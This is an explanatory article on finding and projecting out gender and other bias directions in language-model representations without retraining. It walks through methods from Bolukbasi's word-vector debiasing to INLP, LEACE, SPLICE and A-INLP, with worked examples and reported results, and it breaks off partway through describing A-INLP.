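# Removing bias-carrying components from language model representations without retraining

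## What is a bias-carrying component of a language model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. An autoregressive language model writes by picking one token, adding it to the text, and computing new probabilities from the longer text. Inside the model, each token is represented by a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A bias-carrying component is some part of those vectors, or of the model that computes them, that shifts the output towards a stereotype or towards toxic language. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to find and remove such components directly instead of retraining the model on different text.

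Biased text is easy to elicit from a language model. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, gave sentence openings to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". The researchers scored 500 continuations per group with a classifier trained to rate how favorably a text portrays a group. The occupations GPT-2 produced portrayed women less favorably than men, Black people than white people, and gay people than straight people.

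A recent test found milder bias. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) had Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, complete openings such as "After receiving their degree, Lisa wants to become a", using fifteen female and fifteen male names in turn. Female names often led to "nurse" and "teacher". "Lawyer" was almost equally likely for both groups, while "doctor" was about one and a half times as likely after a male name as after a female one.

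### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers with the same design. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. Given the opening "The woman worked as a", for example, the model first splits the text into tokens, here most likely one per word, and looks up a stored vector for each. At this point the vector for "a" is the same as it would be in any other sentence.

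Each layer then adds two terms to the vector at every position. One comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes a weight for each token up to and including the current one, multiplies those tokens' vectors by the weights and by a learned matrix, and sums the results. This is how information from "woman" can reach the position of "a", three words later.

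The other addition comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with a learned pattern (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products) and passes the result through a non-linear function to get its activation. It then adds its own fixed value vector, scaled by that activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a whole layer in one line:

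hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. After the last layer, only the hidden state at the final position, that of "a", matters for the next word. The model rescales it and takes its dot product with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, of which there are about 32,000 in Meta's LLaMA-2. That gives every token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

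P(word | context) = exp(h · w) / Σ exp(h · v), with the sum running over all tokens v

Here h is the final hidden state and w is the word's output vector.

Because the final hidden state is a sum, each word's score is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write the score as one term for the original token vector, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward layer. This split is exact if the final rescaling is treated as a constant. One can therefore calculate how much of the lead of "nurse" over "doctor" comes from a particular head or neuron. This covers only the direct effect, since whatever a neuron adds in layer 5 also changes what later layers compute.

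### How a concept can lie along a direction

Attention heads and neurons are components built into the model's architecture. A component can also be a direction in the space of hidden states along which one concept varies. For example, the vector from "king" to "queen" points in roughly the same direction as the vector from "man" to "woman", and that shared direction represents gender.

A toy model with two coordinates shows how such a direction affects a prediction. The first coordinate represents gender, with positive values for female, and the second indicates that an occupation should come next. Suppose the hidden state after "The woman worked as a" is (1, 2) and the vocabulary has only three words.

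| Word | Output vector | Score with gender part | Probability | Score without it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 50.6% | 2 | 33.3% |
| clerk | (0, 1) | 2 | 30.7% | 2 | 33.3% |
| doctor | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 18.6% | 2 | 33.3% |

The gender part of the hidden state raises "nurse" and lowers "doctor". For "The man worked as a", the hidden state would be (−1, 2) and the two words would swap places. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes all three words equally likely. In a real model, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and the gender direction may not line up with any one of them, but the operation is the same. One measures how far the hidden state extends along the direction and subtracts that part, which is called projecting out the direction. One direction may not be enough for race or religion, which have many groups. In that case,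 several directions together span a subspace, and one can subtract the part of the hidden state that lies in it.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give good evidence for this picture in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They distinguish three meanings of the claim that a concept is a direction: that the differences between word pairs for the concept point in a similar direction, that a linear formula can read the concept off a hidden state, and that adding the direction to a hidden state changes the concept in the output. They prove that these meanings coincide under certain assumptions. In LLaMA-2, the word-pair differences were aligned for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested. They also added increasing amounts of the male-to-female direction to the hidden state for "Long live the". "Queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king"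 fell out of the top five. The balance between "king" and "King" did not change, so the edit did not affect capitalisation.

Training determines only the model's output probabilities. Stretching the space of hidden states and shrinking the space of word vectors to match leaves those probabilities unchanged but does not preserve right angles. Two directions that are perpendicular by the usual formula may therefore still mix concepts, and subtracting one can disturb the other. Park and colleagues correct for this with statistics of the word vectors. They also point out that a classifier fitted to hidden states can pick up accidental correlations. For example, if the French texts in a sample were mostly about men, the direction it found for French would contain some maleness.

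Not every concept is represented as a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list gender, sentiment and detoxification among the concepts for which researchers have found directions, but days of the week lie on a circle and numbers, in some models, on a spiral. The result can also depend on how researchers define the concept. In a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99%. Similarly, some studies define gender by noun pairs like "king" and "queen" and others by sentences about nurses, and a direction found with one definition may not work for the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a concept is a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, definition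 and dataset. They also note that the proofs in Park's work cover only the last layer, whereas the experiments on sentiment and detoxification find the strongest effects in the middle layers.

### Encoding, stereotype, unequal treatment and toxicity

The word "bias" covers several things in this literature, and a method that removes one of them may leave the rest untouched.

A model encodes a group when its hidden states carry the information that the text is about, say, a woman. The model needs this information to continue a story about a woman with "she" and to connect ovarian cancer with female patients in a medical answer. In the toy model, if "waitress" has the vector (1, 1) and "waiter" has the vector (−1, 1), "waitress" is more than seven times as likely as "waiter" after "The woman worked as a". Removing the gender part makes the two words equally likely, so the model loses accurate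 information about English.

A stereotype links a group to something that does not follow from belonging to it. The usual test is to swap the gendered word and see whether the prediction changes. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) call a model locally biased if its next-word probabilities differ between "he worked as a" and "she worked as a". Taken literally, this criterion also counts a preference for "waitress" after "she" as bias, so it cannot by itself distinguish a stereotype from the plain encoding of gender. A more useful example from the paper is "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", where both "man" and "surgery" make "doctor" more likely. The effect of "man" is unwanted, but any edit should preserve the effect of "surgery".

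Stereotypes can override what the text states. In an experiment from *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model continued a story that began with "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, but a small share made the nurse a woman, usually by introducing a male character who meets her. Encoding the nurse's gender correctly would have prevented this error.

Unequal treatment concerns decisions such as who gets an interview, a loan or a university place. Liang and colleagues call this allocational harm and distinguish it from harm done by what a text says about people. One can contribute to the other, but they do not always change together. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines 2,400 stories from each of four versions of the open model OLMo 3. The stories were about invented workers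 in 15 occupations, and the prompts left out the worker's gender. The versions were the raw model and the model after each of three stages of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The odds that the worker was a woman rose to 2.3 times those of the raw model after the first stage and 3.1 times after the last, but the raw model's occupational stereotypes persisted. The paper also cites JobFair, a résumé-ranking benchmark on which commercial models favoured female candidates across several industries. A model can thus write stereotyped stories and still favour women when it ranks applicants, so a test on stories is weak evidence of how it will treat applicants.

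Toxicity depends on the tone and content of language. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier: "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. "The woman worked as a nurse" is not toxic, however often a model writes it, and an insult can be toxic without mentioning any group. But classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that name a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". A method that lowered toxicity scores by making a model avoid such mentions would therefore look successful even though it had damaged the model's encoding of the group.

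### From fixed word vectors to hidden states

The idea of subtracting a gender direction is older than today's models. Ben Schmidt proposed it in a 2015 blog post, and *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version that became standard. The paper used word2vec, which gives every word one fixed vector, here of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. Programs for tasks like web search used such vectors as a kind of dictionary, so gender bias in the vectors could affect search results. If "computer programmer" lies closer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine may rank John's page above Mary's when the pages are otherwise the same.

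Bolukbasi et al. (2016) took the difference between the two word vectors in each of ten pairs, such as she–he and woman–man, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They then listed 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "mother", and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words in the vocabulary. They treated all other words as neutral and removed their component along the gender direction. Finally, they adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words were equally far from each neutral word, such as "babysit".

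Crowd workers judged 19% of the analogies from the original vectors to be stereotyped, compared with 6% from the edited vectors. For "he is to doctor as she is to …", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the edited vectors gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the gender associations of occupations might be useful statistics in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality because a program that acts on such statistics can amplify them.

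That method cannot be applied directly to a transformer. It relies on a list of words that should or should not have a gender, but in a transformer the same word can belong in either category depending on its context. The hidden state of "nurse" should not carry a gender in "the nurse arrived", but it should in "my brother, the nurse", where "brother" comes earlier and the next pronoun should be "he". Liang and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing fixed word lists with a classifier that generalises to new contexts.

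The running sum creates a second difficulty. An edit to a word vector in a dictionary persists, but a transformer computes new hidden states at every layer for every token it generates. If someone subtracts the gender direction from the hidden state of "a" after layer 10, an attention head in layer 11 can copy gender information back from the vector for "woman" three positions earlier. An edit therefore has to specify the layers, positions and times at which it applies, which edits to word vectors in 2016 did not have to do.

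### What "without retraining" means, and how researchers measure the result

A method works without retraining if it does not train the model's weights any further. It may still fit a small classifier to stored hidden states to find a direction, and it may edit the weights once by a formula. The main motive is to avoid the time and computing that retraining takes. Liang and colleagues note that training large models occupies hundreds of machines for weeks, which makes it hard to start over each time somebody discovers another bias.

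*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compares methods that retrain the model with methods that don't. One retraining method swaps "he" and "she" in a body of text and trains the model further on the result. Others leave the weights unchanged and either fit a classifier or a subspace and project it out, or lower the probability of words that the model would produce when prompted to be discriminatory. A method that avoids training can still be slow to run. Gehman and colleagues tested one that adjusts GPT-2's hidden states while it generates text, and each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2.

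Most of these studies report some version of three measures.

- **Stereotype score.** The share of test items on which a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, for example "our housekeeper is Mexican" against "our housekeeper is American". A score of 50% means no preference. Meade and colleagues put GPT-2 at 62.65% for gender.
- **Toxicity score.** A classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how toxic a text is, averaged over a model's continuations of test prompts. Some studies report the worst of several continuations instead. When Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each harmless prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text for 48% of the prompts.
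- **Perplexity.** A measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and so a check on whether an edit has damaged it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among 20 tokens; lower is better.

The measures need to be read together, because a model that picked sentences at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50%. StereoSet, the test set with the housekeeper item, therefore also includes a nonsensical option ("our housekeeper is computer") and measures how often a model ranks a meaningful sentence above it.

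## How is such a component found and taken out?

Removing a concept from a hidden state requires choosing a direction and how much to subtract along it. For word vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) derived the direction from ten word pairs and computed the amount with a dot product. Later methods change one or both choices.

### Three ways to find a direction

All three start from hidden states at one layer, for texts whose group the researcher knows. Here h is the hidden state and z is the group label, for example +1 for texts about women and −1 for texts about men.

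The simplest direction is the difference of group means. One averages the hidden states of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean of h where z = +1, minus mean of h where z = −1

This needs no training, but d picks up everything that differs between the groups on average, including accidental differences in topic.

Paired sentences reduce that problem. Researchers write sentences that differ only in the gendered word, such as "The man worked as a" and "The woman worked as a", and subtract one hidden state from the other. Whatever the two sentences share tends to cancel. The differences from many pairs never point in exactly the same direction, so researchers stack them as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular vectors. The first singular vector is the direction along which the squared differences have the largest sum, the second has the largest sum among directions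 perpendicular to the first, and so on. The first few span a subspace. The average difference should not be subtracted first, as it would be in standard principal component analysis, because it captures what the differences have in common. The method's weak point is the choice of pairs, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) criticizes for relying on intuition about which words define gender.

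The third way is to train a linear classifier and use its weights w as the direction. The classifier computes a score w · h + b and predicts one group if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training finds the weights that give the best predictions.

These methods can give different answers even on clean data. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates:

h = (z + e, e)

Here e is a signal unrelated to the group, and z and e are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The four hidden states are equally likely: (2, 1) and (0, −1) for the first group, and (0, 1) and (−2, −1) for the second. The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only along the first coordinate, as do pairs with the same e. But the best classifier has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly z. The second coordinate carries no information about the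 group by itself, but it gets a large weight because it cancels the noise in the first.

### Three ways to subtract it

Orthogonal projection is the operation from the toy model of the nurse and the doctor. With u as the direction scaled to length 1, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

The part of h along u becomes zero, and everything perpendicular to u stays the same. Removing a subspace means doing this for each of several perpendicular directions.

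Zero is not always a neutral value, however. Suppose one group averages 7 along u and the other averages 5. Setting both to zero produces hidden states unlike anything the next layer received in training. Affine editing puts a chosen constant c in place of zero:

h′ = h − (h · u) u + c u

When c is the midpoint between the group means, here 6, the average hidden state of each group moves by only 1. Adding the same constant to every hidden state cannot make the groups easier to tell apart, so affine editing hides the group as well as orthogonal projection does. Setting c to the overall mean instead minimizes the average squared change. If 90% of the texts came from the first group, the overall mean would be 6.8, but the midpoint would still be 6 because it does not depend on the mix of groups in the sample.

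An oblique projection uses two vectors instead of one:

h′ = h − (a · h) d, with a · d = 1

The vector a measures how much of the concept is present, and d is the direction in which one subtracts it. In an orthogonal projection, a and d point the same way. In the example above, the best vector for measuring z was (1, −1), but the groups differed along (1, 0), which suggests why one might want a and d to differ.

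### INLP and RLACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, uses classifier weights and orthogonal projection.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the hidden states.
2. Project out its weight vector w. All hidden states now satisfy w · h = 0 (they lie in the "nullspace" of w), so the classifier gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected hidden states and project out its weights too.
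4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

The weight vectors from successive rounds are perpendicular, so the projections combine into a single matrix. One can apply that matrix to the representations of new text without knowing the text's group, as Liang and colleagues later did while a model was generating text.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier told male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, whereas earlier work had removed only the he–she direction.

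The two-coordinate example casts doubt on that conclusion. INLP's first classifier has the weights (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves (e + z/2, e + z/2), which still contains z, and a new classifier can predict the group correctly 75% of the time. The second round leaves (0, 0), which removes e as well. INLP needed two rounds, although the group means differ along one direction, because it subtracted along the vector that best measures the concept instead of the one along which the groups differ.

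Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found the same on real word vectors. One projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on WEAT, which tests how close words for men and women are to words for topics such as careers and family. The researchers doubt that INLP was removing subtler bias, since most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

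RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), which Ravfogel and other colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses the projection with future classifiers in mind. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor, which tries to recover the concept, and a linear transformation of limited rank, which tries to prevent this:

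maximise over P the smallest prediction error that any linear classifier can reach on P h

P is an orthogonal projection that may remove only a fixed number of directions. In the example, with one direction allowed, the best P removes (1, 0), because a classifier could still beat chance if P removed any other direction. Most problems have no formula for the solution, so a program must search for it by improving the projection and the classifier in small steps.

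### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed that the search is unnecessary by proving that linear classifiers can predict the group no better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean hidden state.

One direction of the proof shows that if all groups have the same mean hidden state, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. Classifiers train by minimising a loss, and the usual losses are convex, so the loss at an average score is never higher than the average of the losses. If we replace each hidden state with the mean of its group, a linear classifier's score becomes the average of its scores over that group, and by convexity the average loss cannot increase. When the group means are equal, every text now has the same vector, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.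 Its loss on the original data therefore cannot be lower than that of the best constant guess.

Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier that makes the best constant guess can lower its standard cross-entropy loss by adding a small weight along the difference, so the constant guess was not optimal.

The theorem covers a classifier's loss but not its accuracy. For example, a coordinate could be 3 for a quarter of group A and −1 for the rest, and −3 for a quarter of group B and 1 for the rest. Both groups then average zero, so logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight, yet the rule "positive means B" is right 75% of the time. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to image vectors from photographs of faces and measured how often linear classifiers ranked a random member of one group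 above a random member of the other. The score was exactly 50% on the original sample but 54–55% on new photographs. The guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers.

Many edits make the group means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest average squared change:

LEACE(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data correlate with the group, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula centres the hidden state, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with the group, converts that part back to the original space and subtracts it.

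With two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to an oblique projection:

LEACE(h) = h − d × [d · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [d · Σ⁻¹d]

LEACE subtracts along the difference of means d, but it computes how much to subtract using Σ⁻¹d, which accounts for how the coordinates vary together. In the example, d points along (1, 0) and Σ⁻¹d points along (1, −1). The amount is therefore (z + e) − e = z, and subtracting it from the first coordinate leaves (e, e).

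| Method | Edited hidden state | Mean squared change | Best linear accuracy in guessing z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (z + e, e) | 0 | 100% |
| INLP, one round | (e + z/2, e + z/2) | 0.5 | 75% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Orthogonal projection along d | (0, e) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (e, e) | 1 | 50% |

Orthogonal projection and LEACE both remove z, but only LEACE keeps e in the first coordinate. This can matter in a language model because the later layers have fixed weights, so a neuron that takes e from the first coordinate would receive nothing after an orthogonal projection.

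Hiding the group only requires that the edit delete the direction d. It does not restrict where the edited vectors lie, and LEACE uses this freedom to keep them closer to the originals than orthogonal projection does. Ravfogel and colleagues had argued that orthogonal projection does the least harm because it moves each vector to the nearest point of the nullspace. That is true if the edited vectors must lie in that nullspace.

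Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, a Google model that reads a whole passage at once, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. LEACE was the only method to reduce gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close to chance but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP did not reach it. Editing the vectors lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly predicted women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors. Giving women and men the same average vector therefore does not guarantee equal treatment within each profession.

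Methods also differ widely in how many directions they remove. LEACE never has to remove more than k − 1 directions for k groups, because there are at most k − 1 independent differences between the group means. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, LEACE removed 17 directions. INLP removed 360, and classifiers could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

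LEACE removes so little that one can apply it at every layer, which prevents a later attention head from copying the concept back from another position. An edit at layer 3 changes the hidden states at layer 4, so in the procedure Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing, they compute the edit for the first layer, apply it, run the model up to the second layer, compute the next edit there, and so on.

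They also tried it on autoregressive models, again erasing parts of speech, and measured how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of ordinary text. LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits before the edit, 0.69 after random directions were removed, and 1.73 after LEACE. They also tested spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the singular vectors of the covariance between hidden states and labels and removes them by orthogonal projection. With two groups, this is the same as projecting out the difference between the group means. After SAL, LLaMA needed 3.24 bits, more than the 2.90 needed by a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Since both methods erase the same linear information, much of SAL's damage must come from altering other information in the hidden states.

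Oblique projection can make vectors longer. In early experiments, LEACE made the hidden states of some models grow until the computation failed. Mixing in some of SAL's orthogonal projection solved the problem. Parts of speech are a much broader concept than a stereotype, and losing them would hurt any language model, so the part-of-speech experiment is better evidence of the methods' precision than of their effect on bias.

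### When the concept is correlated with something useful

In the example, e was unrelated to the group, but in real data other features are often correlated with it. Suppose that the first coordinate is gender, z, with +1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is profession, y, with +1 for nurses and −1 for doctors. The texts are split evenly between women and men, and between nurses and doctors, but 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the doctors are men, so the correlation between y and z is 0.6.

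The hidden state is (z, y), and the groups now differ along (1, 0.6), because women in these texts are more often nurses. To make the group means equal, LEACE must also change the profession coordinate, which gives (0, y − 0.6z). The table shows the effect on the second coordinate, along with the result for SPLICE, a variant discussed below.

| Text about | Share of texts | Profession coordinate before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
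|---|---|---|---|---|
| a woman who is a nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| a man who is a nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| a woman who is a doctor | 10% | −1 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| a man who is a doctor | 40% | −1 | −0.4 | −0.625 |

The overall average is now zero for both women and men, as the theorem requires. But the two most common kinds of text, about female nurses and male doctors, are now much closer together, so noise will make them easier to mistake for each other. Among nurses, the profession coordinate now reveals gender, which it did not before.

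He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the useful label and the concept are correlated, no edit can equalize the group means both overall and within each profession while keeping a linear signal for profession. Their main test used vectors from a model for chest X-rays. The useful label was a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which is used to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. A linear classifier ranked a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one 91% of the time before LEACE was applied and 73% of the time afterward. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as happened with the female nurses in the table.

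He and colleagues propose removing only the differences among examples with the same useful label. In the nurse example, this variant of LEACE turns (z, y) into (0.6y, y). Profession stays intact, and gender can be guessed only as well as profession predicts it. On the X-rays, the same approach brought the classifier back up to 87%. Ravfogel and colleagues had already included a similar option in INLP in 2020, training each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

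Whether that is the right goal depends on the application. A hospital that shares X-ray data does not mind if the diagnosis reveals something about the treatment. In a language model, however, the link from "nurse" to "she" may be the stereotype one wants to remove, and an edit made within each profession leaves that link in place by design.

SPLICE, from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keeps LEACE's goal of equal group means and adds a second condition (later papers call it SPLINCE). The covariance between the hidden state and a chosen task label must stay exactly as it was:

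Cov(h′, z) = 0 and Cov(h′, y) = Cov(h, y)

SPLICE uses the linear edit that satisfies both conditions with the smallest average squared change. Both conditions can be met only if the two covariances point in different directions. In the nurse example, LEACE lowers nurses' average on the profession coordinate from 1 to 0.64. SPLICE brings it back to 1 by stretching what is left after the removal.

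The stretching adds no information. Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier, trained on the edited vectors with no penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions whether the edit was SPLICE, LEACE or SAL. This is because all three delete the same directions, and only the deleted directions determine what a linear classifier can still learn. The choice of method matters when the later weights are fixed, as they are in a language model that isn't retrained.

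The researchers tested this case by editing the last layer of Llama models. They gave the models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for how stereotypically male it is and another for how male it is by definition, so "waiter" scores high on the second and "waitress" low. They then used a regression to estimate how much each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", where a factor of 1 means no effect.

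| Model and edit | Effect of stereotype | Effect of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| with SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| with LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| with SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| with SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| with LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| with SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods remove the stereotype effect and slightly reverse it. SAL also removes most of the model's factual association between "waitress" and women, and on Llama 3 so does LEACE. SPLICE keeps more of this association, but on Llama 2 it increased the effect by half. When the researchers edited the last nine layers instead of one, the effect reached 78.17, five times the original. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model can identify which of two professions a pronoun refers to, SPLICE beat the other methods on two of three Llama models, but its accuracy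 fell as the researchers applied it to more layers. Holstege and colleagues list as a limitation that preserving a covariance regardless of side effects can distort the rest of the hidden state.

### Which labels the methods need

Every method so far requires a group label for each hidden state in the sample, and SPLICE also requires the task label. This is manageable for a classifier, since each biography gives one vector and has one gender and one profession. But a text generator has a separate hidden state for every token. In "My brother, the nurse, said that", it is hard to say which tokens should count as male, and whether the label should describe the person in the sentence, the word itself or the stereotype that the word evokes.

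Belrose and colleagues labelled about four million tokens by part of speech using spaCy, a program that tags grammar automatically. No comparable program exists for stereotypes. Holstege and colleagues combined 11 sentence templates with 219 professions to make 2,409 training prompts, and labelled only the hidden state at the end of each prompt. These labels are reliable, but the resulting direction is based on the ends of short sentences about professions and may not be the right one in the middle of a story.

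Belrose and colleagues derive an even smaller edit for cases where the label of the hidden state being edited is known. It subtracts the difference between the mean of the group with that label and the overall mean. This edit would be even harder to use during generation, because someone would have to supply the label for every new token.

For website users, the protected label is often missing because companies may not be allowed to collect it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with text that users wrote about themselves. The data come from four communities on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where many users have a short "About me" profile. The task is to predict from a question and an answer whether other users rated the answer as helpful.

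H-SAL works like SAL but uses a vector for the author's profile instead of a group label. A language model converts each answer into a vector x and each profile into a vector p. H-SAL computes the covariance between x and p across all authors and projects the singular vectors with the largest singular values out of x. Profiles mention places, employers, degrees and native languages, so they supply many such directions, while a binary label can supply only one. The researchers removed 50 directions and trained a new classifier on the resulting vectors. They used the actual group labels only to evaluate the outcome and to run SAL for comparison.

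They measured the gap between groups in how often the classifier correctly recognised helpful and unhelpful answers. These are some of the results in percentage points, averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

| Groups and community | No edit | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Reputation, StackOverflow | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
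| Display name, SuperUser | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

Removing 50 random directions changed most gaps only slightly, so the reductions for country and reputation depend on which directions are removed. The evidence for gender is weak. The researchers inferred gender by matching display names with British baby names, which left few users, and the uncertainty interval for the last figure in the table runs from about 4 to 22.

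Shao and colleagues report that H-SAL often matches or beats SAL, but SAL removed far fewer directions in that comparison. When both removed 50, SAL's gap for display names on SuperUser fell to 2.7, slightly below H-SAL's, while H-SAL still did better for country on StackOverflow. H-SAL also reduced accuracy more, by 0.7 to 3.9 points compared with at most 1.3 for SAL. These losses are larger than they look because chance accuracy is 50%. In the worst case, country on the Mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, a loss of more than a third of the classifier's advantage over chance.

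H-SAL can work only if profiles reveal the protected attribute and overlap with the answers in the relevant directions. Nobody can check this for a new dataset without labels. Choosing how many directions to remove is also hard without labels. The researchers used 50 because it reduced bias the most, which they could see only because they had labels. They suggest choosing the number from a sharp drop in the singular values or from a limit on lost accuracy, but the singular values decline smoothly in the example they plot. The method also assumes one profile and one vector per answer, so it does not provide the token-by-token labels that a text generator would need.

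## Does filtering at every generated word make text less biased?

In 2021, Liang and colleagues ran the first full test of projection on a model that writes text. They adapted INLP to filter each time GPT-2 chooses a token, a method they called autoregressive INLP, or A-INLP. It narrowed most of the measured gaps between GPT-2's texts about men and about women, and lowered the stereotype score for religion to 50%. In a later comparison, Meade and colleagues found that INLP helped a little with gender, did almost nothing for race or religion, and made GPT-2 clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Results from repeats on newer models mostly resemble those of Meade and colleagues.

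### How A-INLP works

Before any text is written, A-INLP needs a list of bias-sensitive words and a projection matrix.

To build the list, Liang and colleagues took the GloVe vectors of ten word pairs, such as she–he and mother–father, found the main directions along which the pairs differ, and kept the 500 other words that extend farthest along them. These included "captain", "commander" and "football" for men, and "pregnant", "diva" and "midwife" for women. For religion, they used triplets such as church–mosque–synagogue. Five annotators judged the top 100 words for each group and found that 32% of those for Islam were severely negative, such as "terror". GPT-2's own word vectors gave a worse list, with "the", "in" and "and" among the most male words and "protein" and "aircraft" among the most Muslim ones.

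To get the projection matrix, the researchers collected contexts (sentences or beginnings of sentences) and labelled each by the sensitive words in it. Some came from templates like "The woman was known for", and others from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, transcripts of the series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. The researchers then ran INLP on GPT-2's vectors for these contexts, training 80 classifiers in a row for gender and 50 for religion. By the end, the classifiers' accuracy had fallen to about 33%, which is chance for three classes.

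The researchers discarded sentences with sensitive words from more than one class. This solves the labelling problem by giving each context a single label, but it also leaves out difficult cases. For example, if "nurse" is on the female list, "My brother, the nurse, said that" never reaches the classifier.

Once the matrix P is ready, GPT-2 writes each token in four steps.

1. It computes the final hidden state h and the usual probability p\*(w) of every token w.
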